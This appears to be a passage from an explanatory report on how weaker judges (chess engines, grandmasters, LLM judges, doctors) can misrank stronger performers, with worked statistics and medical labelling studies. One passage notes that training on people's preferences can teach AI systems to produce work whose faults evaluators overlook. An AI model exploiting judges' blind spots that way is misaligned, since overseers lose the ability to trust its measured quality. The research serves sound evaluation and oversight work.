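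This agreement is stronger evidence than most agreement between judges because it compares a weak judge with a much stronger one, Rybka 3, which Regan and colleagues called the best chess engine available when they wrote. It still doesn't prove the judges right, since all four programs could share a preference. Capablanca's calm style, for example, may give any program fewer chances to detect errors. Regan and colleagues say this scoring method is likely to favour quiet players over those who steer games into difficult positions. They accepted that the top and bottom places seemed established but thought that Crafty's ability to rank players better than itself still "needs to be justified".

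### Which errors averaging removes

A judge can be wrong about many moves and still rank players correctly, because its errors tend to average out. Suppose a program typically misjudges a single move by 0.5 pawns, and two players truly differ by 0.03 pawns per move. The uncertainty in one player's average is 0.5 pawns divided by the square root of the number of moves. The uncertainty in the difference between the two players is about 1.41 times that.

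| Moves scored per player | Uncertainty in the difference | True difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.03 | 17% |
| 2,200 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.03 | about 1 in 90,000 |

A gap of 0.03 could easily be luck with 500 moves from each player, but not with 10,000. Crafty's scores for Karpov and Kasparov differed by less than 0.002 pawns. With errors as large as in this example, a judge would need about 700,000 moves from each of them to establish a gap that small, but Karpov's title matches supplied a little over 5,100.

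Some error doesn't average out but also doesn't affect the ranking. A program that misjudges positions will sometimes prefer a worse move to the best one, so even a perfect player would appear to lose points. If this adds 0.05 to every player's average loss, all the scores are too high but the players stay in the same order.

Error that depends on the player does affect the ranking. Suppose an attacking player truly loses 0.10 pawns per move and a cautious player loses 0.13. The program mistakes many good sacrifices for errors, so it overestimates the attacker's loss by 0.06 and the cautious player's by only 0.01. It scores them at 0.16 and 0.14, which wrongly ranks the attacker below the cautious player. Scoring 10,000 moves from each player would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

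Guid, Pérez and Bratko looked for this kind of error by comparing each champion's score at shallower depths with the score at 12 plies. They found that the shift was about the same for every champion. But the 12-ply scores also came from Crafty, so any unfairness that remained at that depth, such as Crafty's treatment of Kasparov's bishop move, would not appear in the comparison.

### Checking move scores against results

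Regan and colleagues compared move-based scores more directly with game results. In one test, they grouped players with nearly equal ratings, from about 2100 to about 2700. They modelled each group's choices with imaginary players who made mistakes at different rates. The resulting measure of skill rose with every 100-point step, from 1.07 for the lowest group to 1.32 for the highest. Although each group supplied about 13,000 to 31,000 positions, the gap between the top two groups was less than twice its margin of uncertainty.

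When players are judged on a small number of games, the difficulty of the positions matters a great deal. Karpov shared first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979 with 12 points from 18 games, yet he matched Rybka 3's first choice on only 49.9% of moves, the lowest figure among the ten players. Regan and colleagues' model, which accounts for the choices available in each position, predicted that a player of world championship standard would match on 51.1%. Karpov had therefore played about as well as expected in unusually unclear games.

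Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist in Toulouse, used Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, to judge the world champions. CNRS News reports that the program evaluated more than two million positions from the champions' 26,000 games. Alliot estimated how likely each champion was to make a mistake in a given position, then simulated matches between them. For the many champions who had actually played each other, his method predicted the results better than Elo ratings did. This is good evidence that move quality, as measured by a strong program, predicts who wins, but it doesn't show that a weak program can measure move quality well.

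### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

Programs overtook people at chess long ago, so grandmasters are now the weaker judges. The clearest evidence of how they respond to stronger play comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The researchers wanted to know whether it had ideas that people lacked, and whether they could teach these to four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind.

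They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers v. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares its preferred line of play with lines it rejects. The researchers looked for a v containing as few non-zero numbers as possible that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step, where z is the network's activity in a position. Such a direction is one that the preferred line increases more than the rejected lines do. (For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.)

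To test whether the concept behind each direction could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating it. They kept the concept only if this version improved on new examples, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because they fit AlphaZero's games no better than human games.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

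| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

If the grandmasters had graded AlphaZero by whether it played their own preferred move, they would have marked it wrong on three-quarters of the first set of puzzles. The positions were atypical because the researchers had looked for ones where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, but it is in positions like these that a very strong player can be better than a strong one.

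In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking the opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move.

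The grandmasters appreciated such ideas once they had seen the moves that followed. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", though sometimes also "not natural". A grandmaster may reject a move when shown it alone but accept it when shown the whole line, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of Fischer and Kasparov.

It is hard to say how much the grandmasters learned, because there were only four of them, there was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues note that the exercise may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. The correct answer was always AlphaZero's own choice, so a grandmaster who had learned one of its mistakes would have gained points. The concepts also had to be teachable to a weaker network, so the study provides little evidence about ideas that were too difficult to teach.

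The grandmasters' praise is also weak evidence that they can judge such moves, since they presumably knew that the solutions came from a program far stronger than they were. A direct test would mix AlphaZero's moves with plausible but inferior ones and ask grandmasters to grade them without knowing which were which. Strong programs could play out each position many times to establish which move was better. Repeating the test with and without the line of play that follows each move would show how much the grandmasters' judgement depends on that explanation.

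Other work suggests that people can recognise part of what a strong network does. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that AlphaZero's internal activity predicted many human chess concepts, although the network had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, encoded them with only 50 to 65% accuracy. A network's final decisions may therefore be harder to explain in familiar terms, though neither finding shows how well a grandmaster would grade its moves.

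### From programs judging champions to people judging AI

The Crafty studies show that being weaker than the performers does not in itself disqualify a judge. Even inconsistent experts should be able to rank AI systems that clearly differ, as long as they have enough work to average over and their mistakes don't depend on which system produced the work.

Experts rarely make that many judgements. Crafty scored 37,000 positions in under two weeks, whereas each comparison in GDPval took a professional over an hour. If the experts' errors were as large relative to the gap between two AI systems as in the example above, experts would need to make about 2,200 judgements of each system, which would take 4,400 hours at an hour per judgement.

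Crafty was also weaker than the champions overall, but not in every respect. Programs are particularly good at short tactical calculations, and even champions get these wrong. By Crafty's count, about 1% of Capablanca's moves and 5% of Steinitz's lost at least a pawn. If these blunders were equally serious on average for both men, they account for at least a third of the gap between them. A human expert may have a similar advantage over an AI system in some respects. For example, a doctor who is worse at diagnosis might still notice that the system has overlooked a patient's allergy. Where the expert has no such advantage, Crafty's example gives much less reason to trust their judgement.

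The champions also never learned to play for high scores from Crafty. Steinitz, for example, died in 1900, long before the program existed. But developers train AI systems on people's preferences, which can teach a system to produce work whose faults people overlook. Two systems trained in different ways may then benefit from the judges' errors to different degrees, and averaging their judgements will not correct for this.

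Even under good conditions, Crafty reliably separated only the champions at the top and bottom of the list. Developers often need to compare a new model with its closest competitor, and those two may be about as close in ability as Karpov and Kasparov.

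## When does a weaker judge put better performers lower?

The chess studies showed that a judge who makes many mistakes can still rank performers correctly. The ranking depends on which items the judge gets wrong, so even a few mistakes can reverse it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out much of the mathematics. Its experiments use LLM judges, but its proofs apply to any human or machine judge that is sometimes wrong.

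### A judge who reverses the order

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge is right on 80. Performer A is right on those 80 and five more. Performer B is right on the same 85 and ten more, so B has 95 right answers to A's 85.

A scores 95 against the judge's answers, and B scores 85. Both match the judge on the 80 questions that all three answer correctly. The judge is wrong on the other 20, so a performer gains a point there only by making the same mistake. A does this 15 times and B does it 5 times. A performer who answered every question correctly would score 80, while one who copied the judge would score 100.

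Dorner and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, a weaker judge's scores rank performers in exactly the reverse of their true order if every performer is right wherever the judge is right. The effect is smaller with more than two possible answers, because a judge and a performer can be wrong in different ways. If each question had four options and performers who erred chose at random among the wrong ones, A would average 85 and B about 82.

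Real performers fit this condition only roughly, since even a very strong one will miss some questions that the judge gets right. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research on classification programs, in which a better program was mostly right wherever a worse one was. They also tested a realistic case using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They replaced its answer key with the answers of Llama-3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions, and used this key to score the ten models that topped a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

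### Shared errors decide the order

For 100 yes-or-no questions, a performer's score against the judge's answers is

100 − judge's errors − performer's errors + 2 × shared errors

An error by only one of them makes them disagree and costs the performer a point. When both make the same error they agree, so the formula, which has already subtracted that question twice, adds two back. The judge's errors are the same for everyone, so only the last two terms can change the ranking. Here is how the judge from the example would score A and B if the errors fell differently:

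| How the errors fall | Score for A (85 right) | Score for B (95 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Performers err only where the judge also errs | 95 | 85 |
| Errors are unrelated | 71 | 77 |
| Performers err only where the judge is right | 65 | 75 |

If the errors are unrelated, a judge with accuracy a and a performer with accuracy b agree at a rate of

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is Guid and Bratko's chess formula with only one possible wrong answer. For A it gives 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. The order is correct, but a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that unrelated errors multiply the expected gap by 2a − 1, where a is the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 60% of the time would therefore shrink ten points to two, and finding the better performer would take many more questions.

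A makes ten more errors than B, so by the formula the judge places B lower only if A shares at least six more errors with the judge than B does. In general, the judge places the better performer lower when the difference in shared errors is more than half the difference in total errors.

A judge can be very accurate and still meet that condition. Suppose two performers, A and B, take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and give the same answer on 800. Of the other 200, B is right on 120 chemistry questions and A is right on 80 history questions, so B is ahead by 40. The judge answers 72 of the 80 history questions correctly, but only 72 of the 120 chemistry questions. If the judge also answers the other 800 correctly, the judge is 94.4% accurate. But the judge's answers give A 120 points on the disputed questions (72 in history and 48 in chemistry) and B only 80, which puts A ahead by 40.

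The 800 questions on which the performers agree can't affect their order, so a judge can be accurate on all of them and still rank the worse performer first. True answers to the 200 disputed questions are enough to show which performer is better.

Dorner and colleagues also ran the opposite test on MMLU, with an artificial judge that was right on only 60% of the questions but made random errors. It ranked the models in almost exactly the right order. Llama-3 70B was a far more accurate judge but ranked them much worse.

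### Ignorance and misconceptions

Overlapping errors may explain why weak judges rank performers well in some fields and badly in others, although none of these papers tests that explanation. Suppose the question is whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. A judge who guesses at random will mark the right answer correct half the time, so two performers who differ only on questions like this will score about the same. A judge who believes that Sydney is the capital will mark the right answer wrong every time, and the better performer will score lower. Misconceptions can therefore reverse the ranking, whereas ignorance mostly narrows the gap between performers, unless the judge knows one performer's subjects better than the other's.

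If this is right, a weak judge should do well where most judging errors are slips, or come from a limitation that the performers don't share. That was probably true of Crafty, a chess program whose weaknesses differed from those of the human champions it ranked. A weak judge should do badly where a whole profession holds a false belief that the best performers have abandoned. The doctors who had all learned to dismiss the same faint shadow on X-rays would be an example.

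### How much errors overlap in practice

The best measurements of overlap compare AI models with each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

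Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two strong models both give the right answer, they count as having made the same error. This would happen more often with accurate models, so it could account for part of the trend.

Kim and colleagues then used individual models as judges. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This pushes scores closer together, but it reverses their order only if the overstatement falls by more than one point for each one-point rise in true accuracy.

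*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a judge rated the less accurate of two models higher. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, assessed written answers to exam questions without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy.

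Human experts may not share errors with AI systems to the same degree. In the study of skin photographs, dermatologists and networks struggled with the same images, but they may have given different wrong diagnoses.

Adding judges does little if they all make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine LLM judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent judges that would be equally useful:

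9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

Even when errors are unrelated, a panel is often a poor use of judges' time. Dorner and Hardt asked how best to use a fixed number of judgements to find the better of two performers on yes-or-no items. They proved that, when that number is large, one judgement each on many items beats a majority vote on fewer. A search of nearly five billion combinations of smaller numbers found no exception. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a vote among three is right 89.6% of the time, so the measured gap grows from 60% to 79% of the true gap. Spreading the same judgements over three times as many items leaves the gap at 60% but divides the random error by 1.73, which helps more. The result assumes that extra items are easy to produce, but professional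 tasks can take hours to write. It can also fail if the judges' errors favour the worse performer.

### What 95% agreement with the truth can hide

Agreement with the truth is better evidence than agreement among judges, but a judge with high agreement can still rank performers in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks answers as right or wrong and is correct 95% of the time for every performer. The five mistakes in every 100 answers raise a performer's score by five points if they are all wrong answers marked right, and lower it by five if they are all right answers marked wrong. A performer whose true score is 80 could therefore get 85, while one whose true score is 88 could get 83.

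Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's verdicts on each model are correct at a rate r, the model's measured score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. The judge is therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten points when 95% of the verdicts are correct. The best AI models often differ by a few points at most. To guarantee the order of two models that are two points apart, more than 99% of the verdicts on each would have to be correct.

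In the worst case, a weaker judge ranks better performers below worse ones. A bias that is the same for everyone doesn't cause this because, as in the chess example, it doesn't affect the ranking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that one LLM judge marked essays lower than trained human raters did, by an average of 31% of the score range. Such marks are useless as absolute scores, but they could still put the essays in the right order.

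Even a judge who knows nothing can reach high agreement. Suppose a performer is right 95% of the time and a judge rejects 5% of the answers at random. On average, the judge gives the performer the correct score, and 90.5% of the verdicts are right. To detect this, Dorner and colleagues suggest averaging the share of right answers the judge accepts (here 95%) and the share of wrong answers the judge rejects (here 5%). The result is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

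### Correcting a cheap judge with a few true labels

If researchers have the true verdicts for some items, they can estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 82% of 10,000 answers from an AI system, and researchers know the true verdicts for another 200 answers chosen at random. The judge accepts 166 of those 200, but only 152 of the 200 are right. It therefore overcounts by 14 answers in 200, or seven percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the system's accuracy is 82 − 7 = 75%.

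This estimate has two sources of random error. According to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), one shrinks with more verdicts from the judge, and the other shrinks only with more true labels. With 10,000 verdicts the first is already negligible, so a million more would barely reduce the total error.

If the judge wrongly accepted 20 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected six, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 285 true labels and no judge. A refined version of the method, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, raises the equivalent number of true labels to about 320.

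The judge's own verdicts can't replace the true labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for pairwise comparisons. If a judge keeps choosing the longer of two answers, the longer answers may be better or the judge may favour length, and both explanations predict the same choices. In 48 sets of real comparisons, the data contained no information about which explanation was right, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change that. A researcher can tell the explanations apart with true labels, or by showing the judge short and long versions of the same content, where any preference must be due to length.

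### Why a weaker judge saves at most half of the true labels

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues shows that any such correction can save at most half of the true labels if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the performer's answers. A researcher who would otherwise need 1,000 true labels still needs at least 500, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The theorem covers every method that gives the right answer on average, if the items are a random sample and the method uses no information about them beyond the verdicts and the true labels.

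The limit follows from counting mistakes. Suppose a performer gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge makes 50 mistaken verdicts. If the judge catches 40 of the wrong answers, the ten missed ones account for ten of the mistaken verdicts, and the other 40 must be right answers that the judge rejected. So only half of the judge's 80 rejections are correct. However many wrong answers the judge catches, the judge will also reject at least as many right ones.

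The possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. At best, cheap verdicts multiply the value of each true label by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When no more than half of the judge's rejections are justified, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed two. If the performer is right wherever the judge is right, the factor is much smaller and the saving is at most one ninth. In the opening example of A and B, the saving is under 1%.

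Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real models. On MMLU, it stayed below two except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It did not reach two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3 70B. On MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions, they compared GPT-4's verdicts on six models with those of human experts. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Earlier studies of such corrections had usually found gains of less than 50%.

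The theory takes the true labels as given, which matters a great deal when the performer is better than any expert. On MT-Bench, the true label was the experts' majority preference. Correcting GPT-4's scores towards that label makes them match the experts' scores, including any error that the experts share. If the experts are the weaker judges, they take GPT-4's role as the judge to be corrected, and the true labels must come from an independent check. For example, if an AI system diagnoses a cancer more accurately than radiologists do, the radiologists' opinions could replace at most half of the biopsies needed to measure its accuracy.

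Tasks where judging is much easier than doing are an important exception. The theorem compares the accuracy of the judge's verdicts with that of the performer's answers. When an answer is as easy to check as a factorisation, the verdicts may be nearly perfect even though the performer often fails. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the performer, and to 20 if the judge makes a tenth as many.

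A judge that is weaker overall could still be stronger in some subjects, and researchers could rely more on its verdicts there. This helped little on MMLU, where the factor stayed below two in all 57 subjects when GPT-4 judged two stronger models.

### Differences that a judge cannot perceive

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from what a judge can tell apart, whereas Dorner and colleagues count a judge's errors without considering their source. Mahran sorts everything the judge might see into groups of items that look identical to the judge (in mathematical terms, a partition). The theory's one axiom is that a judge's behaviour depends only on which group an item belongs to, so the judge must give the same grade to any two pieces of work in the same group, however much they differ in quality.

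In Mahran's worked example, each solution to a maths problem has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer can sort them into ten groups, but can't tell the valid solution from the flawed one in each group. A longer rubric doesn't help unless it covers the reasoning.

Mahran defines the "echo test" to study what such a judge can learn about a performer. The judge presents an item, and the performer passes by returning anything that looks the same to the judge. A performer who misreads every 8 as a 3 must reply identically to solutions ending in 3 and in 8, so fails at least one. But a performer who reads the reasoning and one who ignores it can both pass with identical replies. Mahran proves that no other test the judge can grade reveals more about which distinctions a performer can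 draw.

A judge can therefore certify the differences they perceive, but can't rule out others. A pass shows that the performer can tell apart at least as much as the judge can, but not whether the performer can tell apart more. This suggests that a ranking can contain false ties as well as reversals. If two performers differ only in ways the judge can't perceive, the judge will score them as equal, and the tie will look just like one between true equals.

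A second judge helps only if they see a difference that the first one misses. In the maths example, a judge who reads only the reasoning sees two groups and is much less discerning than the first judge, but together they can tell all 20 solutions apart. Ten more judges who read only the final answer would add nothing.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The theory treats perception as all or nothing. A real judge, however, may pick the better of two very similar performances 52% of the time, which is almost useless for a single pair but informative over thousands of pairs. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to such cases. A pass also counts as proof only if the judge has tried every possible item, which nobody could do for essays or medical cases.

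The echo test measures the ability to draw distinctions, which Mahran separates from competence. A program that repeats its input word for word passes perfectly without understanding any of it. A system must be able to tell two diseases apart to diagnose them correctly, but one that can may still name the wrong disease, so a hospital would need to know more than whether the system passed.

The theory also concerns items that the judge sees separately. Two shades of paint may look identical when seen on different days but different side by side. Mahran treats a pair shown together as a new item, so how the judge sees it can't be predicted from how they group single items. Pairwise comparisons may therefore reveal differences that do not show up in separate grades.

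Mahran's most pessimistic argument is that certifying a judge's perception would require a more discerning judge, whose own perception would then need certifying, and so on without end. This regress is much less worrying where an independent check exists, such as the result of a chess game. A judge who knows the result counts as more discerning in Mahran's terms, so the theorem still holds, but the improvement did not require anyone who understands chess better.

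## How well do doctors' judgements serve as the answer key in medicine?

Developers usually score diagnostic AI against doctors' opinions because what happens to the patient can take years to become clear. But doctors often disagree about the same slide or scan, and sometimes they all miss the same thing. Some researchers have also scored AI systems against patients' later health, which shows what the doctors' answers leave out.

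### How often pathologists agree

Pathologists examining breast tissue under a microscope have to sort a continuous range of appearances into a few categories. From least to most severe, these are benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancerous cells still confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues had 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnose 60 biopsies from a pool of 240. Three internationally recognised specialists produced the answer key by diagnosing every case separately, then holding four full-day meetings to settle their differences.

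| Panel's final diagnosis | Match with panel members' own first diagnoses | Match with the 115 pathologists' diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 91% | 87% |
| Atypia | 80% | 48% |
| DCIS | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 97% | 96% |
| All cases | 90% | 75% |

Pathologists rarely differ about invasive cancer, but on atypia they matched the panel less than half the time. For one atypia slide, 13 of 27 pathologists agreed with the panel, 9 called the tissue benign and 5 called it ductal carcinoma in situ. A woman with that biopsy might have had surgery or no extra monitoring, depending on which pathologist read it.

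The overall figure of 75% probably understates agreement in everyday practice. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* points out that Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose relatively difficult cases. The pathologists also saw only one slide per patient and could not order further stains or ask a colleague. They had some idea of when they might be wrong, since they matched the panel on 79% of the diagnoses they felt confident about and 60% of the others.

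Differences in training probably explain only part of the disagreement. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies again after six months. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but only 53% of atypia cases. Elmore and colleagues' participants matched the expert panel at similar rates, so pathologists seem to disagree with their own earlier diagnoses about as often as with the panel's.

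The panel's verdicts are not necessarily better than the participants'. Before their meetings, the three specialists all agreed on only 180 of the 240 cases. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patients' outcomes better than ordinary pathologists' categories do. In 17 of the cases where the specialists had initially disagreed, the panel's final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one, but using the participants' diagnosis instead hardly changed the results.

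AI researchers use the same kind of answer key. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* took its reference answers from three pathologists, who agreed on diagnoses for 240 digitised biopsies. A program that matched such a panel on every atypia case would have learned where three experts set the boundary of atypia. Only follow-up can show whether that boundary separates the women who will develop cancer from those who won't.

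### What adjudication changes

Discussion can recover some of what individual doctors overlook. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied retinal photographs from people with diabetes, which can damage the retina's blood vessels and eventually cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded the damage in 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade, a procedure called adjudication.

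Adjudication changed 113 of the majority-vote labels, 97 of them towards more severe disease. Each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, with very few false alarms. Their majority vote caught 88%, and they identified the remaining 25 of the 210 cases only through discussion.

A majority vote does badly when the usual mistake is to miss something small. If only one of three specialists notices a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, the other two outvote them, whereas in a discussion that specialist can point it out. Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases where their majority verdict differed from the adjudicated grade. Missed microaneurysms explained 69 of the differences, and another 39 came from disagreement about whether a mark was a sign of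 disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.

The better labels also changed the measured accuracy of an AI system. The figures below show its AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease. AUC is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Version of the program | AUC against the majority vote | AUC against adjudicated labels |
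|---|---|---|
| Earlier program | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier program with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Improved program | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The program improved by 0.034 in total when measured against the majority vote and by 0.044 when measured against the adjudicated labels. The difference was larger for detecting even mild disease, where sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 on the adjudicated labels but only slightly on the majority vote. A microaneurysm fills at most one pixel at the lower resolution and about seven at the higher one. With sharper images, the program could presumably detect microaneurysms that most of the specialists had missed, and the majority vote would have counted these as false alarms. A developer who had only the majority vote might have concluded that sharper images weren't worth the trouble.

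The developers tuned the program on 3,737 other photographs with adjudicated labels, so it could have learned the adjudicators' habits as well as the signs of disease, which may explain part of the extra gain. The specialists also refined the grade definitions as they talked, so some labels changed because of a new convention about where "moderate" begins.

A more basic limit of adjudication is that the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. If all three overlooked the same microaneurysm, they never looked at that photograph again, and it stayed in the answer key as healthy. Reviewing a sample of the unanimous cases would catch some of these errors, but not those the specialists missed again. Another kind of scan, or the patient's eyesight some years later, would be a better check on those.

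### What a written verdict leaves out

An AI tool can score well against expert labels and still disappoint the experts who try it. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a large US hospital while it evaluated five AI tools. The tools outlined brain tumours, estimated children's age from hand X-rays, looked for breast cancer on mammograms and on ultrasound, and sorted chest X-rays by urgency. Their published results were impressive, with an AUC of 0.989 for the hand X-ray tool, for example. But none of the five met expectations in the hospital's own trials. One radiologist complained that the brain tool's outline of a tumour included half the scalp.

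Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing "know-what", the verdict an expert writes down, such as "malignant", from "know-how", the practice by which the expert reaches it. That practice includes comparing older scans, considering the patient's history and deciding when to order another test. Labels record only the verdict, so a tool trained on them learns to connect images with verdicts without the other information and habits that experts use when the image alone is unclear.

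In the mammogram tool developers' study, radiologists judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier mammograms, so that the comparison with the software would be fair. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, a radiologist who worked that way in practice would be committing malpractice. The study therefore compared the software with radiologists who lacked information they would normally use.

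The distinction between know-what and know-how is useful, but the hospital's trials do not show that expert labels caused every failure. The developers of the mammogram tool had used biopsy results as their answer key. The hospital then tested the tool mostly against one radiologist's opinion, so some of its apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. A member of the department admitted that both the tool and the radiologist had often been wrong. Differences in equipment or patients could also have made the tools less accurate at the hospital than in their developers' tests.

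The trials made the radiologists doubt their own answers. One who had helped to test the hand X-ray tool said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." The hospital still explored three of the five tools further. One radiologist thought the existing method for measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be an improvement. The chest X-ray tool only changed the order in which doctors read the images, so its mistakes mattered less.

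### Using patients' pain as the answer key

Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that doctors developed decades ago from studies of white British patients. The grades predict pain poorly, as some people with mild damage on an X-ray are in severe pain and others with serious damage feel little. Black patients in the United States also report more pain than white patients with the same grade, which many researchers have attributed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

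Researchers tested that explanation on 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, rather than to reproduce radiologists' grades. They then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not seen.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%. Much of the pain that doctors had attributed to life outside the clinic therefore seems to have had visible causes in the knee. The network's predictions also worked within each racial group, so it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray. A version trained without any Black patients explained much less of the gap.

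The features that radiologists usually record accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. The rest must come from something else in the image, but the researchers could not identify what. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades.

The radiologists may have graded every knee exactly as the scale requires, but the scale left out something that matters to patients. Adding more radiologists or letting them discuss their disagreements would not have revealed this.

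### Cancers that doctors had not yet found

Manheim imagines an AI system that loses points for detecting a cancer no human can see. There is a close counterpart in breast screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. They knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer in the 39 months after the scan, so they could score the system in two ways.

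| Cancers in the answer key | Number | Share the AI system caught |
|---|---|---|
| Those that doctors found at that screening | 876 | 91% |
| Those, plus cancers found over the following 39 months | 2,001 | 54% |

Both the system and doctors look much worse against the answer key with longer follow-up. The first doctor to read each mammogram flagged only 44% of the 2,001 cancers. Many of the cancers found later were probably invisible at the time of the scan or had not yet begun to grow.

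The system flagged a quarter of the 336 "interval" cancers, which are found between screenings, often because the woman notices symptoms. It also flagged a quarter of the 789 cancers that doctors found at the next screening. In total, it flagged about 280 women's cancers months or years before they were diagnosed. Under the shorter key, all of these count as false alarms, as Manheim feared.

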